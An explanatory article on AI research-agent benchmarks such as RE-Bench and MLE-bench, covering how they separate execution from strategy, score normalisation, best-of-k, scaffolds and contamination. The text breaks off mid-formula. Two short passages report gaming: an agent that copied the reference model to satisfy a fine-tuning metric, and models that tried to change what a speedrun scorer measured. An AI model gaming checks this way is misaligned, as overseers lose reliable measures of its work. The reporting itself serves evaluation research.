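# Execution and strategy in AI research-agent benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

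## What research-agent benchmarks test, and how execution differs from strategy

A research-agent benchmark is a set of machine-learning research tasks for an AI system and a rule for scoring what it submits. The tasks resemble ordinary work in an AI laboratory, such as making a training program run faster, raising a model's accuracy on a dataset, or reproducing the experiments in a published paper. Researchers build these benchmarks to find out how much of AI research AI systems can already do themselves, and they often give human experts the same tasks for comparison.

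Research requires both execution and strategy. Execution is turning a chosen plan into working code, completed runs and well-tuned settings. Strategy is choosing what to try, dividing time and compute (the processor time that experiments use), changing course in response to results, and judging when the work is good enough. A system can be good at one and poor at the other, and a benchmark score usually reflects a mixture of both.

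### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, but cannot start a program or open a file. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to write code, run it and read the results. The software developer Simon Willison writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses a 1995 definition of an agent as any computer system that acts on its own in an environment to meet its design objectives. A research agent's environment is typically a computer with some data and a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most neural networks.

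The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and rules for the loop. When the model produces a command, the scaffold runs it and puts the output into the model's next input. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of long research runs and found that scaffolds also return error messages so that the model can try again, compress the growing history, and keep a list of tasks across many experiments. Some papers call the scaffold a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses both words, but it also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the tests and collects the grades.

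Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. This complicates the study of strategy in particular, because a scaffold can make some of the strategic decisions. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that keeps a code change only when it improves the score, and others that grow a tree of alternative versions and return to promising branches. Even with the same model, these agents will abandon and revisit ideas differently, so an agent's good strategy doesn't always come from its model.

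### One round of research

Suppose a script takes 60 minutes on one GPU to train a small language model to a target loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors). The agent has ten hours of GPU time to find a way to reach the same loss sooner.

The agent reads the script and chooses an approach, such as replacing the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model's internal weights after each batch of data. It writes the new optimiser, connects it to the rest of the script, fixes the crash that follows and starts a run. The result is 52 minutes. The agent then either submits what it has or starts another round, in which it keeps tuning the optimiser or tries something else.

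In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a target loss on eight GPUs as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

### Four strategic decisions

*Picking an approach* comes first. METR graded each speedrun record by how non-obvious its idea was, which gives some idea of the range. Shallow ideas included upgrading a software library or changing one number in the settings. One deep idea was a new optimiser, Muon, which developers later used in far larger models. METR estimates that shallow and moderate changes together account for roughly 21-fold of the 31-fold total speedup, so a deep idea isn't automatically the right pick. In the example, a library upgrade would probably save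 a few minutes, while a new optimiser might save half an hour or nothing. The execution work also differs. Upgrading the library means installing the new version and fixing whatever it breaks. Using a new optimiser means implementing its mathematics correctly and searching for a good learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights.

*Allocating time and compute* is the next decision. Ten GPU-hours is enough for ten full runs of the original script, or for a hundred runs that stop after six minutes. Short runs let the agent screen many ideas, but a change that looks good at six minutes can fall behind by the end of a full run. The agent also has to reserve some compute for a final run. Execution then consists mostly of launching the runs, keeping the GPU busy, and saving intermediate results so that a crash doesn't waste an hour.

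*Revising the plan* means deciding why a result was disappointing. Suppose the agent hoped for 35 minutes and got 52. The optimiser may not suit this model, the learning rate may be wrong, or the code may have a bug. Such bugs can be hard to notice. METR reports that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, and that human contributors missed this for months until an AI system found it. Anyone who had varied that setting and seen no effect could reasonably have concluded that it didn't matter. Once the agent has a diagnosis, acting on it is execution again, such as testing the optimiser by itself, trying three learning rates, or restoring the last good version without losing the other changes.

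*Judging whether a result suffices* comes up when the script is down to 40 minutes and one more change gives 39. Training times vary by chance, and the same script might take 38 minutes on one run and 42 on the next, so a one-minute gain from a single run is weak evidence that the change helped. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe human experts who measured this spread in their first experiment and then disregarded any single-run gain smaller than it. The agent must decide whether the improvement is real and, if it is, whether to stop with three hours left. The remaining work is to repeat the run with different random seeds and submit the right file.

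All four decisions take the research problem as given. The common term "research taste" is broader. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines it as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions, and Jaffe and Sherburn also include choosing which problems are worth solving. Most benchmarks supply the problem. The exception is an open-ended task, which has no fixed metric and requires the worker to also decide what would count as an answer.

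Tuning is partly execution, which is finding good settings for a chosen method, and partly strategy, which is deciding to spend the next three hours on settings at all. Studies draw the line between the two differently. In TasteVal, the model under test proposes which settings to vary and a separate coding agent does the runs, so the measure of taste partly reflects skill at tuning.

### How benchmarks keep score

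An automatic scorer, which some papers call a verifier, is a program that grades a submission without human judgment. For the training script, it would run the submitted code, check that the model reaches the target loss and record the time. A script that reaches the target in 40 minutes scores 40, and one that never reaches it fails. Such programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, as Anthropic notes, but they can reject valid work that comes in a form their writers didn't expect. Many benchmarks also hide some data from the agent. The agent may check its progress on a validation set, but the scorer computes the final grade on a hidden test set. Without the hidden set, an agent that tried a hundred variants could submit whichever one happened to suit the visible data.

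A human baseline is the set of scores people got on the same task under stated conditions. Those conditions can determine whether an agent beats the baseline. If an expert cuts the script's runtime to 30 minutes in one working day and to 20 minutes in a week, an agent that reaches 25 minutes beats the one-day baseline but not the one-week baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same budgets and barred the people from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. For each task, they used the best of the attempts by at least two experts, which set a higher bar than the average would have.

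A normalised score is a score rescaled so that fixed points have set values. A common choice puts the starting solution at 0 and an expert's solution at 1:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{start}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $y$ is the agent's raw result. If the script initially takes 60 minutes to run and the expert cuts that to 20, an agent that cuts it to 40 scores (40 − 60)/(20 − 60) = 0.5.

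Other benchmarks use different fixed points, so their scores mean different things. Zou and colleagues divide the agent's improvement by the distance between the best and worst values the metric could take. If an agent raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 85% on a task where an expert reached 90%, it scores 0.5 on the expert scale but 0.05 on Zou and colleagues' scale. AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* uses, sets 0 at the worst score any agent got and 1 at the best published result. It first applies a logarithmic transformation, so cutting an error rate from 10% to 1% counts for as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. A reader can't compare normalised scores from two benchmarks without checking what 0 and 1 stand for in each.

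Best-of-k is the highest score among k independent attempts at one task. Three attempts that score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a best-of-3 of 0.8 and an average of 0.5. Li and colleagues report both figures for each set of three runs, the average to show typical performance and the best to show the highest level they observed. Extra attempts can raise a best-of-k score but never lower it, so comparing an agent's best of ten attempts with a person's single attempt favors the agent. Best-of-k also requires a way to identify the best attempt, which is easy with an automatic scorer and much harder without one.

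### Why a final score hides the mixture

In the script example, the expert's version takes 20 minutes. Two agents each submit a version that takes 40, so both score 0.5. Agent A picked a new optimiser that would reach 25 minutes if used competently, but it set the learning rate badly. Agent B kept the old optimiser, upgraded the library, tuned everything carefully and got nearly all the speed that approach could give.

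As a rough model, an agent's score is the ceiling of its chosen approach multiplied by the share of that ceiling its execution captures. Agent A's approach has a ceiling of 0.875, the score for 25 minutes, and A captured about 57% of it. Agent B's approach has a ceiling of about 0.5, and B captured practically all of it. Better coding would bring A close to 25 minutes but would do almost nothing for B, which needs a better idea. Someone who sees only the scores can't work out either factor, because each agent has one score and two unknowns.

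In real runs, execution and strategy are harder to separate because each affects the other. An agent that codes quickly can fit more experiments into its ten hours, so it may find a good approach without being especially good at choosing one. Li and colleagues similarly note that the same final score can come from finding a good direction early or from long trial and error. Conversely, an agent that starts its last run too late may submit a broken script, which looks like bad coding but results from poor time allocation.

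Ideas that look good on paper often disappoint when someone carries them out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites this gap as a reason not to treat a promising rating as evidence that an idea will survive experiment. A convincing test of strategy therefore has to run the experiments instead of skipping the coding and having experts or models rate the agent's ideas. It also has to keep differences in coding skill from deciding the outcome.

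### Why forecasters want the two apart

Forecasters who ask when AI might automate AI research need to know which ability is improving. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and much less generating and prioritising research ideas. Scores could therefore rise while AI improves slowly at the other parts of research.

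The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats execution and strategy as separate stages. The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", which can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. The next tracks research taste until an AI matches the best human researcher. The model has two stages because experiments require compute. If a laboratory has enough compute for only ten large experiments a month, instant and flawless coding doesn't raise that number, but better choices make each experiment more valuable. In the model, the fastest accelerations after full automation usually come from a feedback loop in which AIs with better research taste help build AIs whose taste is better still. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat taste and software engineering as separate skills, and so predicts when automation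 arrives but not how fast progress goes afterwards.

Studies of research agents differ in how well they separate strategy from execution. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) sorts many of the benchmarks by what they score: improvement on a task's metric, work derived from a published paper, or each stage of the research. The first group includes timed contests such as RE-Bench and machine-learning competitions such as MLE-bench. These allow the most direct comparisons with people, but their scores combine strategy and execution. Replication tasks such as PaperBench test execution more than strategy, because the paper already supplies much of the plan. Studies that score each stage use the record of a run to look for the point where an attempt went wrong. A few experiments give every model the same coding agent, so that differences in the outcome come mainly from what each model chose to try. In open-ended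 projects, people judge the work instead of an automatic scorer. This brings in the decision about what would count as an answer, but makes grading slower and less repeatable.

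## RE-Bench: agents and human experts on the same timed tasks

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a set of seven machine-learning tasks that METR released in November 2024. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same tasks, computers and time limits. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts with the work of agents built on leading models of the time, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. The agents scored higher when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored higher when both had eight hours or more.

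No human or agent worked on a task for longer than eight hours. METR assembled the longer time budgets from separate attempts, and how it did so affects whether the results can show what they seem to show, which is that the agents executed well but had poor strategy, writing code fast and then failing to build on it.

### Seven tasks with a visible score

Neev Parikh of METR, a co-author of the paper, discussed all seven tasks in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in December 2024.

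| Task | The job | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | Write a faster version of one function that runs on a GPU | Shorter running time |
| Fine-tuning script | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what it produces | Shorter running time |
| Scaling law | Predict the best settings for a model by training much smaller ones | Well-chosen settings and an accurate prediction of the loss |
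| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and some other standard operations | Lower loss |
| Damaged embedding | Repair a language model with a corrupted embedding layer | Lower loss |
| Question answering | Fine-tune GPT-2, a small model, with reinforcement learning | A larger model prefers its answers to a baseline's more often |
| Rust contest problems | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming puzzles | More success on the puzzles |

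Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. An embedding layer is the table that turns each word or word fragment into numbers.

The tasks leave choices to the worker. In the scaling-law task, METR limits each experiment to 10^16 arithmetic operations, but the worker has to predict the best settings for a model trained with 5 × 10^17, fifty times as many. The worker must decide which small models to train and how far to trust the trend in their results. In the embedding task, the entries in the embedding layer are in the wrong order, but the worker is told only that the layer is corrupt. A worker who guesses what happened can reorder the entries and recover the original model. Otherwise, the worker can only train the model to compensate for the damage.

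METR wanted tasks where almost anyone could quickly improve on the starting solution and nobody would run out of improvements to make in eight hours. It also kept the hardware requirements modest. No task needs more than six Nvidia H100 GPUs, several need only one or two, and the Rust task runs on a laptop.

Wijk and colleagues call the tasks open-ended, meaning that a better score is nearly always possible. Each task still has a fixed metric, and both people and agents could check their scores as they worked. This is an objection to treating RE-Bench as a test of research in general, because much research gives no such feedback or gives it only after weeks. Deciding whether a result is good enough on RE-Bench mostly means checking the score, so the benchmark tests this decision less well than the other strategic decisions.

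### From raw results to scores

METR normalises the results of every task so that the starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1.

The person who designed the task also wrote the reference solution. Designers generally had expertise in the area and spent a few days to a week on the solution. A solution that beats the reference scores above 1.

In the kernel task, the raw score is the natural logarithm of the kernel's running time in milliseconds. METR lists a starting time of 4.76 milliseconds, which gives a raw score of 1.56, and a reference time of 1.6 milliseconds, which gives 0.47. A kernel that runs in half the starting time, 2.38 milliseconds, has a raw score of 0.87 and a normalised score of (0.87 − 1.56)/(0.47 − 1.56), or about 0.63. Halving the time again adds about as much to the normalised score but saves only half as many milliseconds, so later improvements add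 more to the score per millisecond saved.

In the scaling-law task, the starting solution has a raw score of 0.24 and the reference solution scores 0.84, so a raw score of 0.54 is normalized to 0.5. This has little in common with a 0.5 on the kernel task except its position between a starting solution and one designer's best effort. Averages over the seven tasks combine such scores, so they depend on what a few designers considered a good solution.

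### Who the experts were

METR recruited its experts from professional contacts, students in leading PhD programmes, and applicants who had passed several rounds of its hiring process. It matched them to tasks that suited their backgrounds, and most did only one task. They could search the internet and use language models, so the human baseline includes some help from AI.

Of the 71 attempts, 82% scored above zero, and the other 13 or so ended with no measurable improvement after a full working day. About 17 attempts (24%) matched or beat the reference solution, which its designer had taken much longer to produce. This range is wide for a group of experts, and it matters a lot for the 32-hour comparison.

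Parikh doesn't think the expert group included the best people in the world. METR couldn't recruit many of the strongest engineers, some of whom work at leading AI companies, and the people who came through its professional contacts generally did best. The agents placed between roughly the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts. Parikh expects they would have placed lower against stronger experts.

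### The crossover

METR gave people and agents the same amount of time because this was simpler than matching their spending. Wijk and colleagues report three comparisons between the human experts and the best-performing agents.

| Total time per task | Human attempts | Agent runs, at 30 minutes each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The first 2 hours of one attempt | 4 | Agents score 4 times as high |
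| 8 hours | 1 | 16 | People narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | 4, by different people | 64 | People score twice as high |

The human experts overtook the agents between two and eight hours, probably closer to eight, since their lead at eight hours was still narrow. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate published research, later showed a similar crossover as working time increased.

A score four times as high doesn't mean a solution four times as good. On the kernel task, for instance, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 correspond to running times of about 4.3 and 3.1 milliseconds, so the higher-scoring kernel takes 28% less time.

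The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is also partly due to the human experts being new to the tasks. According to Parikh, people achieved little in the first two hours because they were reading the code and looking up known methods. An agent would write a solution within about three minutes, run it, and often have some improvement within a quarter of an hour. A researcher who had worked with the same training script for six months wouldn't need to spend hours learning the code and methods, and would presumably catch up with the agents much sooner.

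### How best-of-k makes eight hours into 32

To get a human score for 32 hours, METR drew four eight-hour attempts at the same task from different people and kept the highest score. It repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. It did the same for agents, using more runs, each shorter.

Suppose six people each spend eight hours on a task and score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3. The human score for eight hours is their average, 0.57. For 16 hours, METR would take the better score of two people, which averages 0.86 across the 15 possible pairs. For 32 hours, it would take the best score of four people, which averages 1.15, about twice the eight-hour score, even though each person still worked for only eight hours.

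The human experts' lead at 32 hours shows that experts differ a lot and that the best of them are very good. It doesn't show that one person can keep making progress for four working days. If 24% of attempts match the reference solution, four attempts drawn at random have about a 67% chance of including at least one that does.

Best-of-k scoring also makes human scores rise faster as the time budget grows, because extra attempts help most when there are few of them. With normally distributed scores, the best of four attempts is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.77, and the best of 64 about 2.34. Between eight and 32 hours, people go from one attempt to four and gain 1.03 standard deviations, while agents that work in half-hour runs go from 16 to 64 and gain only 0.57. Even if people's and agents' scores had the same spread, the human line would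 rise nearly twice as fast. These figures are only a guide, because many RE-Bench scores are zero and the distribution isn't normal, but they are enough to show that gains beyond eight hours are weak evidence about how well people or agents plan.

METR scored the same human attempts at two and eight hours, without combining people, so the rise between those scores is progress that individuals made. Best-of-k favoured the agents. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that sixteen half-hour runs, each starting from nothing, did much better than a single eight-hour run. If METR had allowed only one long run, people would have overtaken the agents earlier. Best-of-k therefore delayed the crossover and then probably exaggerated the gap that followed.

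The success of those restarts is probably the best evidence in RE-Bench of a weakness in strategy. An agent with eight hours could do the same thing by starting over every half hour and submitting whichever version scored best. Its coding ability would be the same either way, so an agent that does worse in one long run is using its time badly. However, a long run fills the model's input with a record of its own failed attempts, which may make the next attempt worse even if the agent starts with new files. The scaffold controls what the model sees, so it could be partly responsible for the worse result.

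Restarting also isn't always possible. Parikh says the worker must be able to tell which attempt was best and undo the others. RE-Bench mostly meets both conditions. Tokens for an eight-hour agent run cost $123 on average, about a fifteenth of what METR paid a person, so extra attempts were cheap apart from the GPUs.

The small number of tasks is another reason not to rely on the exact ratios. If an agent scores 1.4 on one task instead of 0, its average over seven rises by 0.2. The human data are also limited, with about ten attempts per task. When METR draws four attempts out of ten, the sample includes at least one of the top two two-thirds of the time. The human score at 32 hours therefore depends heavily on about 14 attempts, the top two on each of the seven tasks.

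### A kernel faster than any expert's

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, so writing a good kernel is largely about arranging data so that the chip rarely waits for it. In the RE-Bench task, the worker gets a slow, simple version of a function and tries to write a fast one in any programming language. Tests check that the two versions compute the same thing.

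The fastest kernel came from o1-preview, which beat every human expert who tried the task. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the experts had struggled. METR's reference solution and the best human and agent solutions all used Triton, a language for writing GPU code. Afterwards, a METR employee studied the agent's kernel alongside the human ones, and the team combined ideas from several of them into an even faster kernel.

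Parikh generally attributes the agents' early lead to how fast they read and write, and the kernel task suits that strength. The code is short, and the worker can test its correctness at once and measure its speed directly. An agent can try several kernels while an expert is still writing one. But setting a record also required someone or something to choose a good arrangement of the data, which is a choice of approach. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that the agents of 2024 could only execute.

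It is less clear how much of the choice came from the model. METR ran its agents in its own scaffold, a simple loop, and in AIDE, an open-source scaffold that searches a tree of alternative solutions. Parikh reports that o1-preview did much better in AIDE, so the tree search may account for part of the choice. The record is also the best result from many runs, not a typical one.

### A language model without division

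The restricted-architecture task forbids division, exponentiation and several other operations, which rules out the usual way of building a language model. Nearly all modern language models are transformers, which use division and exponentiation throughout. To weight each earlier word, a transformer computes a number for each one, exponentiates the numbers, and divides them by their total so that they add up to 1. It also divides by a measure of spread to keep the values inside the network from growing too large or too small.

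Parikh concedes that the rules are contrived. METR chose them because nobody had written an online tutorial for this problem. The worker has to figure out what each missing operation was for, then either find a permitted substitute or build something other than a transformer. Anyone who writes a standard transformer from memory and patches it piece by piece may get code that runs but a model that barely learns. More tuning won't help much if the patched design is the problem.

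Parikh says that agents across the benchmark often got stuck in a loop and kept using the approach they had started with. That habit would be especially harmful here, where the rules are meant to make the obvious first approach fail. Parikh attributes it to short-sightedness, saying the agents had trouble planning far ahead and carrying out a coherent series of steps. Parikh doubts that limited memory was the main cause. METR's scaffold cut long messages from the model's input but saved them in files, which the agents almost never opened. This doesn't quite rule out memory, since an agent that never rereads its old results is in much the same position as one that has lost them.

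Other failures involved both execution and strategy. Some agents ran out of GPU memory, an execution problem, then tried again without revising their plan and ran out again. Others made a change based on an unfounded assumption, never went back to check it, and did steadily worse.

METR published transcripts of the agents' runs, which show what each agent tried, in what order, and the reasons it wrote down. One transcript from the fine-tuning task shows a strategy that could not be inferred from a score. The task required the finished model to stay within a set distance of a reference model. The agent proposed skipping the training, copying the reference model, and adding small random changes to some of its weights. This met the numerical requirement but defeated the purpose of the task, and Parikh calls it cheating.

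For the human experts, METR has only scores over time and some notes on their ideas. It didn't film them or log their commands. The agents' transcripts can therefore support the claim that agents stuck to their first approach, but nobody can check from the records whether people were quicker to change theirs. A person's score might have climbed after hour two because they dropped a bad idea, or because their reading had led them to a good one at the start and they were slowly making it work.

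### Later models' success rates

These results describe the models of late 2024. Parikh said at the time that it wouldn't be very surprising if agents matched people at eight hours during 2025. METR kept running newer models on the seven tasks and released the logs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the share of runs that METR counted as successes. The share was 1% for o1-preview, 9% for the better of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19% for OpenAI's o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 97% for its successor, Opus 4.6. No model on the list other than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on half of its runs.

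Unlike a normalised score, a success rate records only whether a run reached a threshold, and because it is averaged over runs, one outstanding run barely affects it. o1-preview could therefore write the best kernel of any participant in the original study and still have a success rate of about 1%. The rates don't rise steadily with newer models, since GPT-5.3-Codex, at 25%, is below the older GPT-5. With only seven tasks, a gap of that size could reflect one or two tasks that happened to suit a model or its scaffold, but the jump to 97% is too large to explain that way.

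The original finding therefore no longer describes the best agents. In 2024, agents needed many fresh starts to keep up with an expert for a day. Opus 4.6 reaches the threshold on almost every run, so it rarely needs a second try to do so. It is harder to tell what has happened to the crossover, because a success rate doesn't show how far above the threshold a run finished or whether an expert with more time would have gone further. Like any final score, it also can't separate better strategy from better execution. The tasks and transcripts have been public since 2024, so later models may have seen some of them in training.

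Other optimisation tasks still separate the models, such as a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the existing record. When they started from an older, slower solution, they mostly adjusted the length of training and other settings. Anthropic's Fable found a new solution that the automatic scorer rated 22% better than the record. All three models also tried to change what the scorer measured, Fable most persistently, so reading the transcripts is as important here as it was in 2024.

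METR has also added other tests, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which was one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September (METR, 2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

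### People working with a newer model

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, compares models by how much they help a person. Every participant had to make a fine-tuning script run faster, much as in the RE-Bench task. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active human time.

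People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 passes 97% of RE-Bench runs, so even a near-perfect success rate left a good deal of room for a better model to be more useful.

The 1.8 figure is a rough estimate. It comes from a single task with a clear metric, and METR presents it as a pilot, in a research note that had less review than its full reports. Differences between people add to the uncertainty. On RE-Bench, some experts made no progress in eight hours while others beat the reference solution. Even with random assignment, one model could get the better engineers by chance unless the groups are large. The figure also counts only the hours people spent working, so computing use and calendar time may not have fallen by the same factor.

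The speed-up also doesn't measure what the people contributed. Both groups had a person in charge, so the comparison shows the value of a better model to someone directing it. Fable 5 might have saved time by making fewer coding mistakes, or by suggesting approaches its user wouldn't have thought of. Measuring the value of human direction would require comparing these results with Fable 5 working alone on the same script, with the same computing and running time. If it did equally well alone, the person's choices added little on this task, but if it did worse, the next step would be to examine which decisions the person had changed.

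## MLE-bench: agents against human leaderboards in machine-learning competitions

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions that OpenAI released as a benchmark in October 2024. They come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions on a given dataset. OpenAI took its human baseline from the competitions' existing leaderboards, whereas METR recruited experts. This gave OpenAI a very large number of human results but no control over how people had worked.

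### Seventy-five old competitions

To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, excluded the less closely vetted community contests, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, with tasks that include predicting taxi fares, detecting melanoma in images and translating drawings of molecules into text. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, excluding model training time, and that 15 would take more than ten hours. Those 22 competitions form MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark.

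The agent gets each competition's description and data. Kaggle often keeps its test-set answers secret, and in those cases OpenAI made a new test set from the public training data. The agent has 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU and must hand in a file of predictions. It can check whether the file has the right format but can't see its score. OpenAI's program then grades the file and works out where the score would have placed on the final human leaderboard.

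MLE-bench awards bronze, silver and gold medals by leaderboard place, under Kaggle's own rules, and its main measure is the share of attempts that earn any medal. The cut-offs depend on how many teams entered. Bronze goes to the top 10% in contests with at least 1,000 teams, the top 100 teams in contests with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller contests. An agent in 90th place wins bronze against either 300 or 900 teams, although it has beaten 70% of the field in the first case and 90% in the second.

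### What a medal compares

Unlike the experts in RE-Bench, Kaggle contestants often spend weeks or months on a competition, and many use their own hardware. They can submit up to five times a day and see a provisional score, which MLE-bench agents can't do. But an agent that enters a 2013 contest on whale calls can use more than a decade of later methods. A medal therefore doesn't show that an agent beat an expert under equal conditions, since some of the differences favour the contestants and others favour the agent.

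The human entrants are also self-selected, ranging from beginners to full-time competitors. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page, which hosts the code and a public leaderboard for agents, lists three competitions where the top score is barely better than the median. In these competitions, a little careful tuning can move an agent from the middle of the field to a medal without any change of approach.

Almost no person could achieve a perfect medal rate. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions, and those people took years to do it.

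### The first results

The best agent in 2024, o1-preview running in AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. AIDE is the tree-search scaffold that METR also used. In the same scaffold, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 3.0%.

Repeated attempts helped. Chan and colleagues estimated how often an agent would win at least one medal in $k$ tries, a measure they call pass@k. If $c$ of an agent's $n$ recorded attempts at a competition won medals, then

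$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all failed. An agent that won one medal in 16 attempts has a pass@1 of about 6% and a pass@8 of 50%. Averaged over the 75 competitions, o1-preview's pass@k rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

That rise is smaller than it would have been if o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, since eight independent tries would then have won a medal in about 77% of them. Its medals must instead have come from a minority of the competitions, while in about two-thirds a typical set of eight tries won nothing. Repeated tries tend to even out bad luck with a crash or a random seed, but not a poor choice of approach or a type of bug that the model can't fix.

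More time helped less, raising GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. It won many of those medals in the first couple of hours. Its medal count sometimes fell during a run because AIDE replaced a medal-winning program with one it wrongly rated as better.

Many attempts failed at basic execution. Only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts in AIDE produced a valid submission, and even o1-preview's rate was only 82.8%. The agents had a tool for checking the submission format but didn't always use it. They also planned their time and compute badly. In two general-purpose scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands, agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full day. Others ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory and ended the run, and agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take.

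In an experiment that varied the hardware, GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. These rates are about the same given the margins of error. In the logs that the researchers read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Winners of Kaggle competitions often publish their methods, and language models train on much of the public web. A model that has memorized the winning method doesn't have to choose an approach, so contamination matters more for strategy than for coding.

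Chan and colleagues ran two tests of whether GPT-4o's familiarity with the competitions affected its performance. They first measured familiarity as the average probability the model gave to each successive word fragment of a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with performance. They then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. The medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They also compared medal-winning code with the top public solutions and found no plagiarism.

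These tests make it unlikely that GPT-4o copied whole solutions. They are weaker evidence against borrowed strategy, since an agent could take the winner's general idea and write new code for it, and rewriting a competition's description leaves its data unchanged. Chan and colleagues don't claim that these results hold for later models, whose training data has had more time to include the same material.

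### How a search scaffold raises scores

With GPT-4o as the model, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts, OpenHands in 4.4% and MLAB in 0.8%. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search for the program with the best validation score. The search works as follows:

1. The model drafts several separate solutions, each a short plan and a complete program. The version in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) starts with five.
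2. AIDE runs each program and records its validation score or its error message.
3. If a program crashed, the model sees the error and tries to repair the code without changing the approach. AIDE limits how many repairs in a row it will allow.
4. Otherwise, AIDE takes the best working program and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser.
5. AIDE adds the new program to a tree of everything tried so far and picks the next one to work on. When time runs out, it submits the program with the best validation score.

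Suppose the task is to identify dog breeds in photographs. Four of the five drafts work, with accuracies of 62%, 74%, 78% and 81%, and the fifth crashes. After a repair, the fifth reaches 76%, so the 81% program is still the most accurate and AIDE branches from it. The model adds randomly cropped copies of the photographs, and accuracy rises to 84%. The model then tries a larger network, which gets 83%, so AIDE returns to the 84% program and prompts the model for a different change.

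AIDE has the model draft several solutions before committing to one, change one thing at a time, and go back when a change fails. This would seem like research discipline in a person, but in AIDE it all comes from what Jiang and colleagues call a "simple hard-coded rule". The rule also stops the model from quitting after ten minutes, which probably explains part of AIDE's lead over the other two scaffolds. The model still has to think of the five drafts and each change, so it makes the most important choice, which is what approach to take. If none of the drafts contains a good idea, the model will spend the day improving a mediocre one.

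Most later agents for these tasks build on AIDE, according to *MLE-World* (2026). *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared AIDE with two of its successors on all 75 competitions, using the same models and hardware for each agent.

| Scaffold | Medal rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medal rate with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

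Changing the scaffold from AIDE to MARS added at least 20 points with either model, while switching to the newer model added 9 to 13 points in any one scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that one model's performance can vary widely between scaffolds, and cautions that such gains come more from the scaffold's design than from the model's reasoning.

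Some of what MARS adds is help with execution. It has the model split its code into several files and test them separately. Other parts are closer to strategy. MARS ranks each program by

$$R = G \times (t/L)^{-0.07}$$

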